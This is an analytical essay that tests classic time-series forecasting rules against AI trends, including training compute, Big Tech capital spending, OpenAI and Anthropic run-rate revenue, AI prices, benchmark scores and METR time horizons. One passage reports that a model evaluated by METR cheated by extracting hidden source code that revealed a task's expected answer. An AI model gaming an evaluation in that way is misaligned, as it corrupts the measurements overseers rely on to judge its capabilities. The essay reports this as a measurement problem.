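In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible limits: power, chip manufacturing, data, and unavoidable delays in the computation. It concluded that training runs of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, according to its summary on the forum LessWrong. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projected that the largest models would use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025.

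For each of these figures and each forecast from the split, the next table gives the constant damping that would turn a 5× trend into the same five-year total. The calculations use Grok 4 as the leading model of 2025.

| Forecast for 2030 | Growth from 2025 | Equivalent damping per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full extrapolation | 3,125× | 0% |
| *AI in 2030* | 1,000× | 8% |
| Split, with faster hardware growth | 700× | 10% |
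| Feasible run, 2024 study | 400× | 15% |
| Split, with hardware growth since 2018 | 140× | 25% |
| M3 rule | 41× | 40% |

Epoch's two projections imply more damping than the 1992 rule for unknown forces and much less than the M3 rule. The projections are not independent, and the 2024 figure estimates what is feasible rather than what developers will do. Epoch's article on lead times implies a similar amount of damping. It moves the date of a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035, the same delay that 15% damping would produce if applied to the 2.2× yearly growth in OpenAI's compute stock.

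Extrapolating the full trend looks hard to reconcile with chip supply. Epoch estimated in *AI in 2030* that a leading training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. If training compute keeps rising by 5× a year and run lengths stop growing in 2027, further growth has to come from using more capacity per run. By mid-2030, a single run would then occupy about 65% of the world's capacity if the total grows by 2.3× a year, the report's rate, or 11% if it grows by 3.3×, Emberson's rate. A run with 1,000 times the compute of Grok 4 would need about 21% or 3.5%, respectively.

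Some of Epoch AI's other work is less optimistic than its projections. In a May 2026 article, Epoch estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute has grown partly because their share has. If a 20% share grows a third faster than the world total, it reaches about 80% within five years, and after that their compute can grow only as fast as total supply. Growing it 4× a year would then require AI capital spending to more than double annually from about $1 trillion. Epoch called this unsustainable without a fundamental economic change, but its November 2026 dashboard described the trends as "set to continue through 2030."

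The two positions can be reconciled because a training run can keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share of a company's chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this could sustain 5× growth in training compute for another one to two years after growth in total compute slows. A forecast of a slowdown late in the decade is therefore consistent with no visible slowdown in 2026. Constant damping fits that pattern poorly because it reduces the growth rate most in the early years.

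*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* informally estimates that the largest training runs will grow from 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2×10²⁸ in 2028. For mid-2028, full extrapolation from Grok 4 gives about 6×10²⁸ FLOP, and the more cautious M3 rule gives about 1.2×10²⁸. The informal estimate is closer to the M3 figure and implies damping the trend by roughly a quarter a year.

By then, a reliable estimate of the largest run's compute would show whether the M3 rule or full extrapolation was closer, because their forecasts differ by a factor of five. It would not distinguish the growth label from the 1992 rule for unknown forces, because those forecasts differ by only about 27% after three years. Even the easier comparison requires developers to disclose their compute or outsiders to estimate it to within a factor of two.

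## AI spending, revenue and prices

Spending on computers set off a dispute about trend extrapolation long before the AI boom. *An Integrative Model of Information Systems Spending Growth* (Gurbaxani and Mendelson, 1990) sought to explain the growth of US spending on information systems. Earlier studies had treated this growth as the spread of an innovation, which usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing as the last organizations adopt it. Gurbaxani and Mendelson added the effect of falling prices. In their data, spending first followed an S-curve, then settled into exponential growth.

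A simplified model with the same two factors (not their published equation) shows how this can happen. S(t) is the S-curve for adoption, P is the price of computing, and ε is the price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Spending is price times use, so it is proportional to

S(t) × P^(1 − ε)

Once adoption levels off, only the price still changes. If it falls by 20% a year, spending grows by about 12% a year when ε is 1.5 and shrinks by about 11% a year when ε is 0.5.

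### Diffusion models against simple trends

Gurbaxani and Mendelson reported that their model forecast better than a linear trend. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, objected that the comparison was unfair because their model used 28 yearly observations and the linear trend only two, and because they calibrated their model on more recent data than the linear trend.

Suppose spending starts at 10 and grows by 15% a year, reaching 329 in year 25. A straight line through the first two years forecasts 47.5 for year 25, 86% too low. A straight line through years 19 and 20 forecasts 270, only 18% too low. Both lines have the wrong shape, but most of the first line's error comes from using old data.

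Collopy, Adya and Armstrong (1994), in *Research Report—Principles for Examining Predictive Validity*, repeated the comparison. They judged the models by their forecasts of held-back data rather than their fit to past data, compared them with well-accepted methods, and made more forecasts. Adjusting for price still improved the diffusion models, but simple trend extrapolations were more accurate than the price-adjusted models.

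Gurbaxani and Mendelson replied in *Research Report—Modeling vs. Forecasting* (1994). They argued that a model meant to explain spending should not be judged by the standards of "black box" forecasting. They also claimed that their critics' results were inferior even by those standards, and that the evidence refuted using linear trends to forecast future spending.

The two sides disagreed about which method had performed better. The dispute concerned a single national series, so neither side could have much independent evidence. Armstrong warns that statistical significance means little for forecasts from successive starting years. The comparison did not use causal-force labels. Both sides accepted that the price of computing affects how much people spend on it, which is the comparison's most useful result for AI.

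### Capital spending at four companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta build most of their own data centers. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put their combined capital spending at $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at about $725 billion, up 77%. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*) and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*).

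The 2025 total is actual spending, and the 2026 total is planned. Both include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The obvious label for capital spending is growth, but two very different forces drive it. A company's capital spending is its revenue times the share of revenue it invests. Alphabet's annual reports give both parts, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Capital spending | Share of revenue |
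|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 182.5 | 22.3 | 12% |
| 2021 | 257.6 | 24.6 | 10% |
| 2022 | 282.8 | 31.5 | 11% |
| 2023 | 307.4 | 32.3 | 11% |
| 2024 | 350.0 | 52.5 | 15% |
| 2025 | 402.8 | 91.4 | 23% |

From 2023 to 2025, capital spending grew 2.8×. Revenue grew 1.3× and capital spending as a share of revenue grew 2.2×, so on a logarithmic scale the rising share accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. If revenue grows 15% in 2026, as it did in 2025, capital spending of $200 billion would be 43% of revenue.

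The growth label fits AI revenue because revenue rose every year and the forces behind it are the kind that Collopy and Armstrong labeled growth in most of their economic series.

The share is harder to label. It stayed near 11% for four years, which suggests a regressing series, but four years are too few to establish a mean, and the company may have permanently become more capital-intensive. Competition pushes the share up, while limited cash holds it back as it rises. Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion of cash in 2025, or 41% of revenue, and to spend more than that the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Neither force clearly dominates, so the label should be "unknown", with a ceiling set by what the company can finance.

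How the share is treated matters far more than the label on revenue. The next table assumes that revenue keeps growing by 15% a year, reaching about $814 billion in 2030.

| Assumption | Capital spending in 2030 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending keeps growing by 74% a year, as in 2025 | $1,460 billion | 180% |
| Capital spending grows by 33% a year, its average since 2020 | $375 billion | 46% |
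| Share stays at 43%, the level implied by the 2026 plan | $350 billion | 43% |
| Share stays at its 2025 level | $185 billion | 23% |
| Share returns to its 2020–2023 average | $88 billion | 11% |

In the first row, the split shows that 74% growth in capital spending has to stop, because a company cannot keep investing 1.8 times its revenue. The capital spending series alone does not show this. The split does not determine where the share will settle, and the remaining forecasts still differ by a factor of four.

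The random walk for the share looks too cautious, because its 2030 forecast of $185 billion is below what Alphabet plans to spend in 2026. A full extrapolation of the 2025 trend would also have been too low for 2026, at $159 billion. For the next year, the company's own plan is better evidence than any of these methods. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, recommends asking managers about events they control, and capital spending is an unusually clear example. In his chapter on evaluation, he warns that inside experts know more but tend to be more biased.

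The parts have all been rising, as with training compute, so the split meets only some of the conditions for decomposition. The parts also share a source of error, because AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are large cloud customers. If the developers' growth stalls, the big companies could lose revenue and cut the share of it they invest at the same time.

### Run-rate revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

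Developers' revenue is harder to measure. The press usually reports a run rate, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, such as one month's revenue times twelve. For a company growing steadily at 3.3× a year, revenue over a calendar year is about 58% of the run rate at the end of that year, so a forecaster who mixes the two measures will see a false jump.

*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025. The Business Times reported a higher figure in August 2026 (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*), and Axios reported a much higher one in September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters reported Anthropic's run rate in August 2026, citing a source (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). All of these figures are unaudited.

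| Company | Date | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |

A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks would mean growth of more than 70× a year. More likely, "over $40 billion" was a loose lower bound, or the two reports counted different things. Armstrong suggests comparing independent sources and averaging them if the forecaster cannot find the error. Averaging does not work here because the figures refer to different dates.

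The label is again growth, but it hardly matters because these series consist entirely of a start-up period, which the 1992 rules would delete from the history. OpenAI's series has two complete years in the table, compared with a median of 21 yearly observations for the M-competition series. Armstrong calls extrapolation from fewer than five observations risky. He cites a study of US population forecasts in which accuracy improved as the history lengthened to ten years and changed little after that.

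Every two-parameter trend fits two observations perfectly, so we cannot tell from past data which functional form is right. The forecasts below are in billions of dollars and start from $20 billion at the end of 2025.

| Method | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Additive trend | 34 | 48 | 90 |
| Multiplicative trend, 40% damping | 67 | 137 | 321 |
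| Multiplicative trend, no damping | 67 | 222 | 8,230 |

Armstrong advises preferring an additive trend for an uncertain growth series because it is more conservative. According to the reported figures, OpenAI had passed the additive forecast for the end of 2026 by August. The multiplicative forecast of $67 billion was much closer, though OpenAI reached it three months early if the Axios report is right. This favors the multiplicative form over a year or so, but it doesn't make $8.2 trillion in 2030 believable. The forecast for that year depends almost entirely on damping.

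A two-point trend also magnifies errors in the data. The undamped forecast for the next year is the latest figure squared, divided by the one before. If the 2025 figure is 20% too high, the forecast for 2026 is 44% too high.

Projecting the acceleration as well would give an implausibly high forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company's revenue and usage grew at about 80× annualized in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *It surprised us* (May 2026). At that rate, revenue triples every three months, and a run rate of $65 billion would grow to over $5 trillion in a year.

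Armstrong reviewed eight studies of acceleration terms, which project a change in the trend. The terms improved accuracy in one study and reduced it in five. He says such a term might help in short-range forecasts of a new product if the forecaster has good causal explanations and good data. For AI revenue, the causal explanations are nearly good enough, but the data are not.

### The price of a fixed capability

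The price of AI looks like a clear example of a decay series. Better chips and algorithms lower the cost of a given result, and competing developers pass much of the saving on to customers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50×. For trends that began after January 2024, the median was 200×.

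Steeply falling AI prices should be forecast with a multiplicative trend. If a price falls from $10 to $2 in a year, an additive trend forecasts minus $6 a year later, while a multiplicative trend forecasts 40 cents. Armstrong recommends multiplicative trends for steeply decaying series to avoid such negative forecasts, and because each yearly fall is smaller than the last.

The decay label again does not specify the rate. At 50× a year, the price falls by a factor of about 300 million over five years, or about 8,000 with 40% damping. Epoch's combined estimate of about 4× a year for better algorithms and hardware implies a factor of about 1,000. That estimate is for training and applies only roughly to running a model, but it suggests that the faster price cuts also came from lower profit margins and from small models that matched older, larger ones. Neither can continue at the same pace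 indefinitely.

The way researchers construct the series also favors the label. They record the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, which can rise only if a company raises that model's price or withdraws it. The series would rarely trend upward even if most customers were paying more, so it almost never becomes contrary and provides little test of the label.

Customers pay for completed tasks, and a completed task costs

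price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

if the customer retries until the task succeeds and can check the result for free. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which developers charge.) Reasoning models often produce many more tokens per attempt because they work through a problem before answering. In this invented example, a customer moves to such a model in year three.

| Year | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Price per completed task |
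|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 2,000 | 50% | 4 cents |
| 2 | $2 | 2,000 | 50% | 0.8 cents |
| 3 | $5 | 20,000 | 90% | 11 cents |

Between years one and two the price per completed task falls by 80%. Between years one and three it almost triples, although the price per token halves. The price of the old capability does not rise, because the customer can still use the year-two model. The decay label suits the price of a fixed capability, but "unknown" suits the price of the tasks customers actually buy, since cheaper tokens lower it and longer answers raise it.

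Input prices can also become contrary series. The hourly price of AI chips rose 30% in 2026, so if its label is decay, the series is contrary and Armstrong and Collopy's rule forecasts no change from the higher price.

Armstrong handled a similar case differently in his chapter on extrapolation. Inflation-adjusted US gasoline prices rose sharply from 1979 to 1981, and he attributed the rise to collusion among oil producers. His forecast returned in a straight line from the 1981 price to the long-term trend by 1987, then followed the trend. It worked well up to 1997. He chose the example after the outcome was known, though he points out that Julian Simon had publicly forecast in 1981 that resource prices would fall.

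Whether chip rental prices return to trend depends on new supply, and six years may be far too long to allow for that return when manufacturers replace their chips every year or two. A return to trend is plausible if the shortage is temporary, but the random walk is a safer forecast if demand keeps growing faster than construction.

### Falling prices and growing use

Spending on computing has grown before while prices fell. In *Dynamic Price Elasticity and the Diffusion of Mainframe Computing*, Tam studied how US organizations responded to mainframe prices from 1955 to 1984, using a model that combined diffusion with price effects. Tam used a quality-adjusted price index, which matters because a new machine could cost more than an old one but less per unit of computing.

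The same calculation for AI uses OpenAI's run rate, which rose 3.3×, from $6 billion to $20 billion. If the price of a fixed capability fell 4× that year, quality-adjusted use grew about 13×. If it fell 50×, use grew about 167×. Attributing all of this growth to price would give an elasticity of 1.9 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. But many customers were new, and two observations are too few to separate the spread of AI from the response to lower prices. Gurbaxani and Mendelson had 28 observations to do this, and Tam had thirty years of data.

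Splitting spending into price and use gives price a clear decay label and use a clear growth label, so this split meets the requirement of opposing forces better than the split of capital spending does. It fails the requirement that each part be at least as predictable as the whole. Estimates of the yearly price fall range from 9× to 900×, and nobody measures quality-adjusted use directly, so the forecaster has to calculate it by dividing spending by price. If both parts then continue their trends, combining them gives the same forecast as extrapolating spending directly, as with road deaths.

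The split can still serve as a check on that forecast. Better algorithms raise the amount of work a chip can do and lower the price of that work by the same factor, so they cancel out of spending. Growth in spending is therefore the growth in computing power divided by the improvement in hardware price-performance. Emberson estimates that the world's installed AI computing power grows 3.3× a year, and Epoch estimates that hardware price-performance improves 1.35× a year, so the value of that computing power would grow by about 2.4× a year.

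A developer with a constant share of the world's computing power and constant profit margins would therefore see revenue grow by about 2.4× a year. To grow by 3.3× a year, it would need a rising share or rising margins, and both have limits. Starting from $20 billion, growth of 2.4× a year gives about $1.7 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of the undamped forecast. Even this is generous, because computing power can keep growing at 3.3× a year only if the companies that build data centers keep raising their capital spending, which they will do only if AI revenue justifies it.

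## AI benchmark scores and task horizons

Forecasts of AI capabilities usually start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers give to each new model. Nearly every benchmark series gets the growth label, because developers train each model to beat the last. The scale used to measure results matters more than the label, because it determines the functional form of the forecast.

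Most AI benchmark results are percentage scores. Epoch AI also combines results on many benchmarks into one number with no upper limit, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a given success rate.

| Series | Possible values | Suitable form | Main weakness |
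|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage score | 0% to 100% | Additive, after a logit transformation | Scores reach the ceiling |
| ECI | No fixed limits | Additive | Depends on a supply of harder tests |
| Time horizon | Anything above zero | Multiplicative | METR runs short of long tasks |

### Scores with a ceiling

A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, so neither of the 1992 functional forms, additive or multiplicative, suits it. If the best score rises from 60% to 80% in a year, an additive trend gives 100% the next year and 120% the year after, and a multiplicative trend gives 107% the next year.

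The usual remedy is to forecast the logit of the score, where *p* is the score as a fraction:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of 60% is 0.41 and that of 80% is 1.39, a difference of 0.98. Adding 0.98 twice more gives 2.37 and 3.35. These convert back to 91% and 97% using p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), so the forecast approaches 100% without passing it.

The logit transformation also changes how large improvements look relative to each other. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) reports that during 2025 the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and from 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions). The first gain is twice the second in percentage points and almost three times the second in logits.

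A score of 100% has an infinite logit. A common fix adds 0.5 to the counts of both right and wrong answers, so a score of 43 out of 43 has a logit of ln(43.5/0.5), or about 4.5.

Armstrong and colleagues added several features to the rule base's list for their 2001 chapter, including "bounded", which marks a series that has a limit. Causal-force labels don't record limits. "Growth" may be the right label for a benchmark score of 90%, but it doesn't show that the score can rise by at most 10 points.

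FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, reached its ceiling in little more than a year. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, gives the first and last of these scores:

| Date | Best score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | −2.9 |
| May 2026 | 48% | −0.1 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 |

An additive trend through the first two scores gives 65% for September 2026, and a logit trend gives 74%. Both are far too low, and the additive trend would have passed 100% by mid-2027. The growth label was right throughout but is no longer useful because Epoch declared the tier saturated. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, rose nearly as fast. Leading models scored in the low single digits when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2025, and Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

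When researchers write a harder test, the forecaster starts again with one observation. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional and technical work on which the best model scored 12%. One score is not enough to estimate a trend, but the forecaster can borrow a rate from an earlier test. If GDPx scores rose at the logit rate of FrontierMath Tier 4 from July 2025 to May 2026, they would reach 50% in about seven months. At the rate from May to September 2026, they would get there in two months.

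### Changed problems and changed harnesses

The September score for FrontierMath Tier 4 is not strictly comparable with the first two, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in an answer key lower the highest score a model can get. If a fifth of the original answers had been wrong (an invented figure), a perfect model would have scored 80%, and a score of 48% would have been equivalent to 60% on the corrected set. Some of the jump after May may therefore come from the correction.

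The harness, the software that connects a model to the test, can have a larger effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The best earlier score was 30%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 six weeks before. A forecaster who compared 99.9% with the earlier 30% would see a rise of 70 points, but the like-for-like rise on the standard harness was 33 points.

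The rule base treats a break between versions of a test as a discontinuity in level. The 1992 rules respond to past jumps by giving the random walk more weight in the level, which makes the forecast more cautious even when the jump had nothing to do with the models. It is better to adjust the older scores before forecasting. If a model has taken both versions of the test, the gap between its scores gives a rough conversion for the older results. If none has, the forecaster should start a new series.

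### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR avoids the 100% ceiling by measuring the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
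3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a straight line in logits. If each doubling of task length lowers the logit by 0.6 (an invented slope), the 80% horizon lies 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, so it is about a fifth as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

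On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours or fails at all longer tasks.

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails, so its task set still limits the horizons it can measure. It marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

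Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer to one task. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. A forecaster could reasonably treat that measurement as an irregular observation and leave it out.

### A backtest from February 2025

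Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated earlier models on a larger set of tasks and found that its 50% horizon was 60 minutes. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI models' 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 1.67 doublings at a doubling time of 207 days. Undamped extrapolation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute task horizon gives 60 × 2^1.67, or about 191 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured 719 minutes.

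The table adds other rates and a later starting point, GPT-5 in August 2025. The rates of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

| Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Measured value ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | Random walk | 60 minutes | 12.0 |
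| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | 207 days | 191 minutes | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | 185 days | 219 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, 214 minutes | Random walk | 214 minutes | 3.4 |
| GPT-5, 214 minutes | 207 days | 394 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, 214 minutes | 135 days | 545 minutes | 1.3 |

Every forecast was too low, and the random walk was the worst from both starting points. The relative absolute error of the 191-minute forecast is 528/659, or 0.80.

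If all the component methods project the same trend, changing the causal-force label from growth to unknown lowers the forecast only from 191 to 180 minutes.

One pair of models is weak evidence, and both backtests end at the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for that model as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy." The forecasts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall below that interval, but the two trend forecasts from GPT-5 fall inside it. Only the longer backtest, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is good evidence that the trend was too slow.

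In March 2026, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter. The 60-minute figure is from before the fix and the 719-minute figure is from after it. Because the fix lowered values, taking both figures from before it or both from after it would leave the forecast error the same size or make it larger.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the growth between two models unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

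*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) sets up a similar check, fitting a trend to models released before coding agents became widely useful and comparing later models with that trend. It excludes models with 50% horizons above 16 hours, which avoids unreliable readings but also lowers the fitted trend by removing the highest recent values.

The ECI provides a second test. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). A straight line through the first two scores gives about 159 for September 2026, which is 8 points too low. The random-walk forecast is 25 points too low. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, an 8-point error corresponds to a factor of three in the horizon,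 similar to the error in the first backtest.

### No label for acceleration

In both backtests, the forecaster predicted the direction correctly but got the rate wrong. With a growth label, the rule base can project the full measured trend, but no label allows a steeper projection.

The rules for a changing trend also move the forecast in the wrong direction. If the basic trend has been changing, rule 87 moves 20 points of weight to the random walk, whether growth has slowed or sped up. The rule belongs to the long-range model, so it would affect only later years, but the same shift in this backtest would lower the forecast from 191 to 152 minutes and raise the error from 73% to 79%. Giving the random walk more weight makes sense when a changing trend is likely to fade, as many economic trends do, but here the trend was accelerating.

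Projecting the acceleration would have improved the forecast only slightly. The doubling time was about 210 days over the long run and 185 days in 2024, a fall of 12%. Another 12% fall gives a doubling time of 163 days and a forecast of about 261 minutes, still less than half the measured value.

A projection in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before becomes absurd at long horizons. If the first doubling takes 207 days, infinitely many doublings take 207/0.1 = 2,070 days, so the forecast reaches infinity in under six years. Armstrong's review found that acceleration terms mostly made forecasts worse, but the series it covered were far more ordinary. A useful "accelerating" label would need both a reason for the acceleration and a date or level at which it stops.

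AI that helps build better AI might be a reason to expect acceleration. It resembles the rare supporting force, in which a trend reinforces itself. But on a rising series, the supporting and growth labels both point up, so switching between them would not add the missing acceleration to the forecast.

### A jump or a steeper slope at Anthropic

The best evidence on this force comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and examined its models' scores on an internal version of the ECI, including those of three unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from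 Anthropic's use of its own AI.

Outsiders cannot check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs, but METR ruled out extra computing power as the main cause.

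Forecasters also need to know whether the index jumped once or began to climb faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump with Anthropic's large Mythos models fits the data well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep afterward. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a single jump could fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out.

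A forecast depends heavily on whether the recent acceleration is a one-off jump or a lasting change in trend. METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year, roughly 1.9 times the old rate of 15. If a one-off jump of 14 points explained the whole difference, growth would fall back to 15 points the following year instead of staying at 29. By Naam's rule of thumb, that 14-point gap corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold difference in the 80% horizon.

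OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The two estimates cover different periods, so they are weak evidence of acceleration.

### Forecasts that people made

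Trend extrapolation missed by a wide margin, but expert forecasts have also missed. Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon that month at 2 hours 17 minutes. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a doubling time of 207 days gives about 1 hour 44 minutes, which is much closer. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is at or below the bottom of METR's later range for Anthropic.

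In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher abandoned a forecast for the end of 2026 after two months. The new guess was a 50% horizon of over 100 hours on the kind of software tasks METR uses. Nobody can score that guess on a test that becomes unreliable above 16 hours, and the researcher doubted that METR could write suitable tasks in time.

Individual writers tend to write about what surprised them, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a standing panel of experts for forecasts it can check later. These include scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and METR's 80% horizon. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

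This agrees with the backtests, but it doesn't show that the panel did worse than a simple method. Showing that would require comparing the panel with a random walk and an undamped trend, both calculated on the day the experts answered and scored on the same outcomes. Without them, it is unclear whether a low forecast from the panel reflects poor judgment or an acceleration that nobody could have predicted.

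### The case for expecting a slowdown

Exponential growth in any real quantity eventually ends. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid, or S-curve, to METR's task horizons, although it calls continued exponential growth plausible. METR replies that the data show no slowing, and that when an S-curve is fitted only to its early part, small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

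The algebra supports METR's second point. A logistic S-curve starts out close to an exponential and falls below it by a fraction equal to the curve's current value divided by its ceiling. With a ceiling of 120 hours, a 12-hour horizon would be 10% below the exponential. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, so the data can neither reveal that ceiling nor rule it out.

Growth in training compute may also slow late in the decade, which would remove one of the main drivers of the trend. A damped trend allows for this without requiring the forecaster to guess a ceiling, though any damping would have increased the error in these backtests.

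A different argument is that benchmark progress overstates progress on real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which also makes them suitable for training. METR responded in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The new tasks may also create another discontinuity in level, so joining the old and new horizons requires models measured on both.

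Naam estimates from company data that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months, without changing its slope. Naam argues that the gap is growing and that the slope is also lower.

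OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The geometric midpoints of those ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, are one doubling apart, so the difference between the logits of the two success rates in either month gives a rough slope for a METR-style curve.

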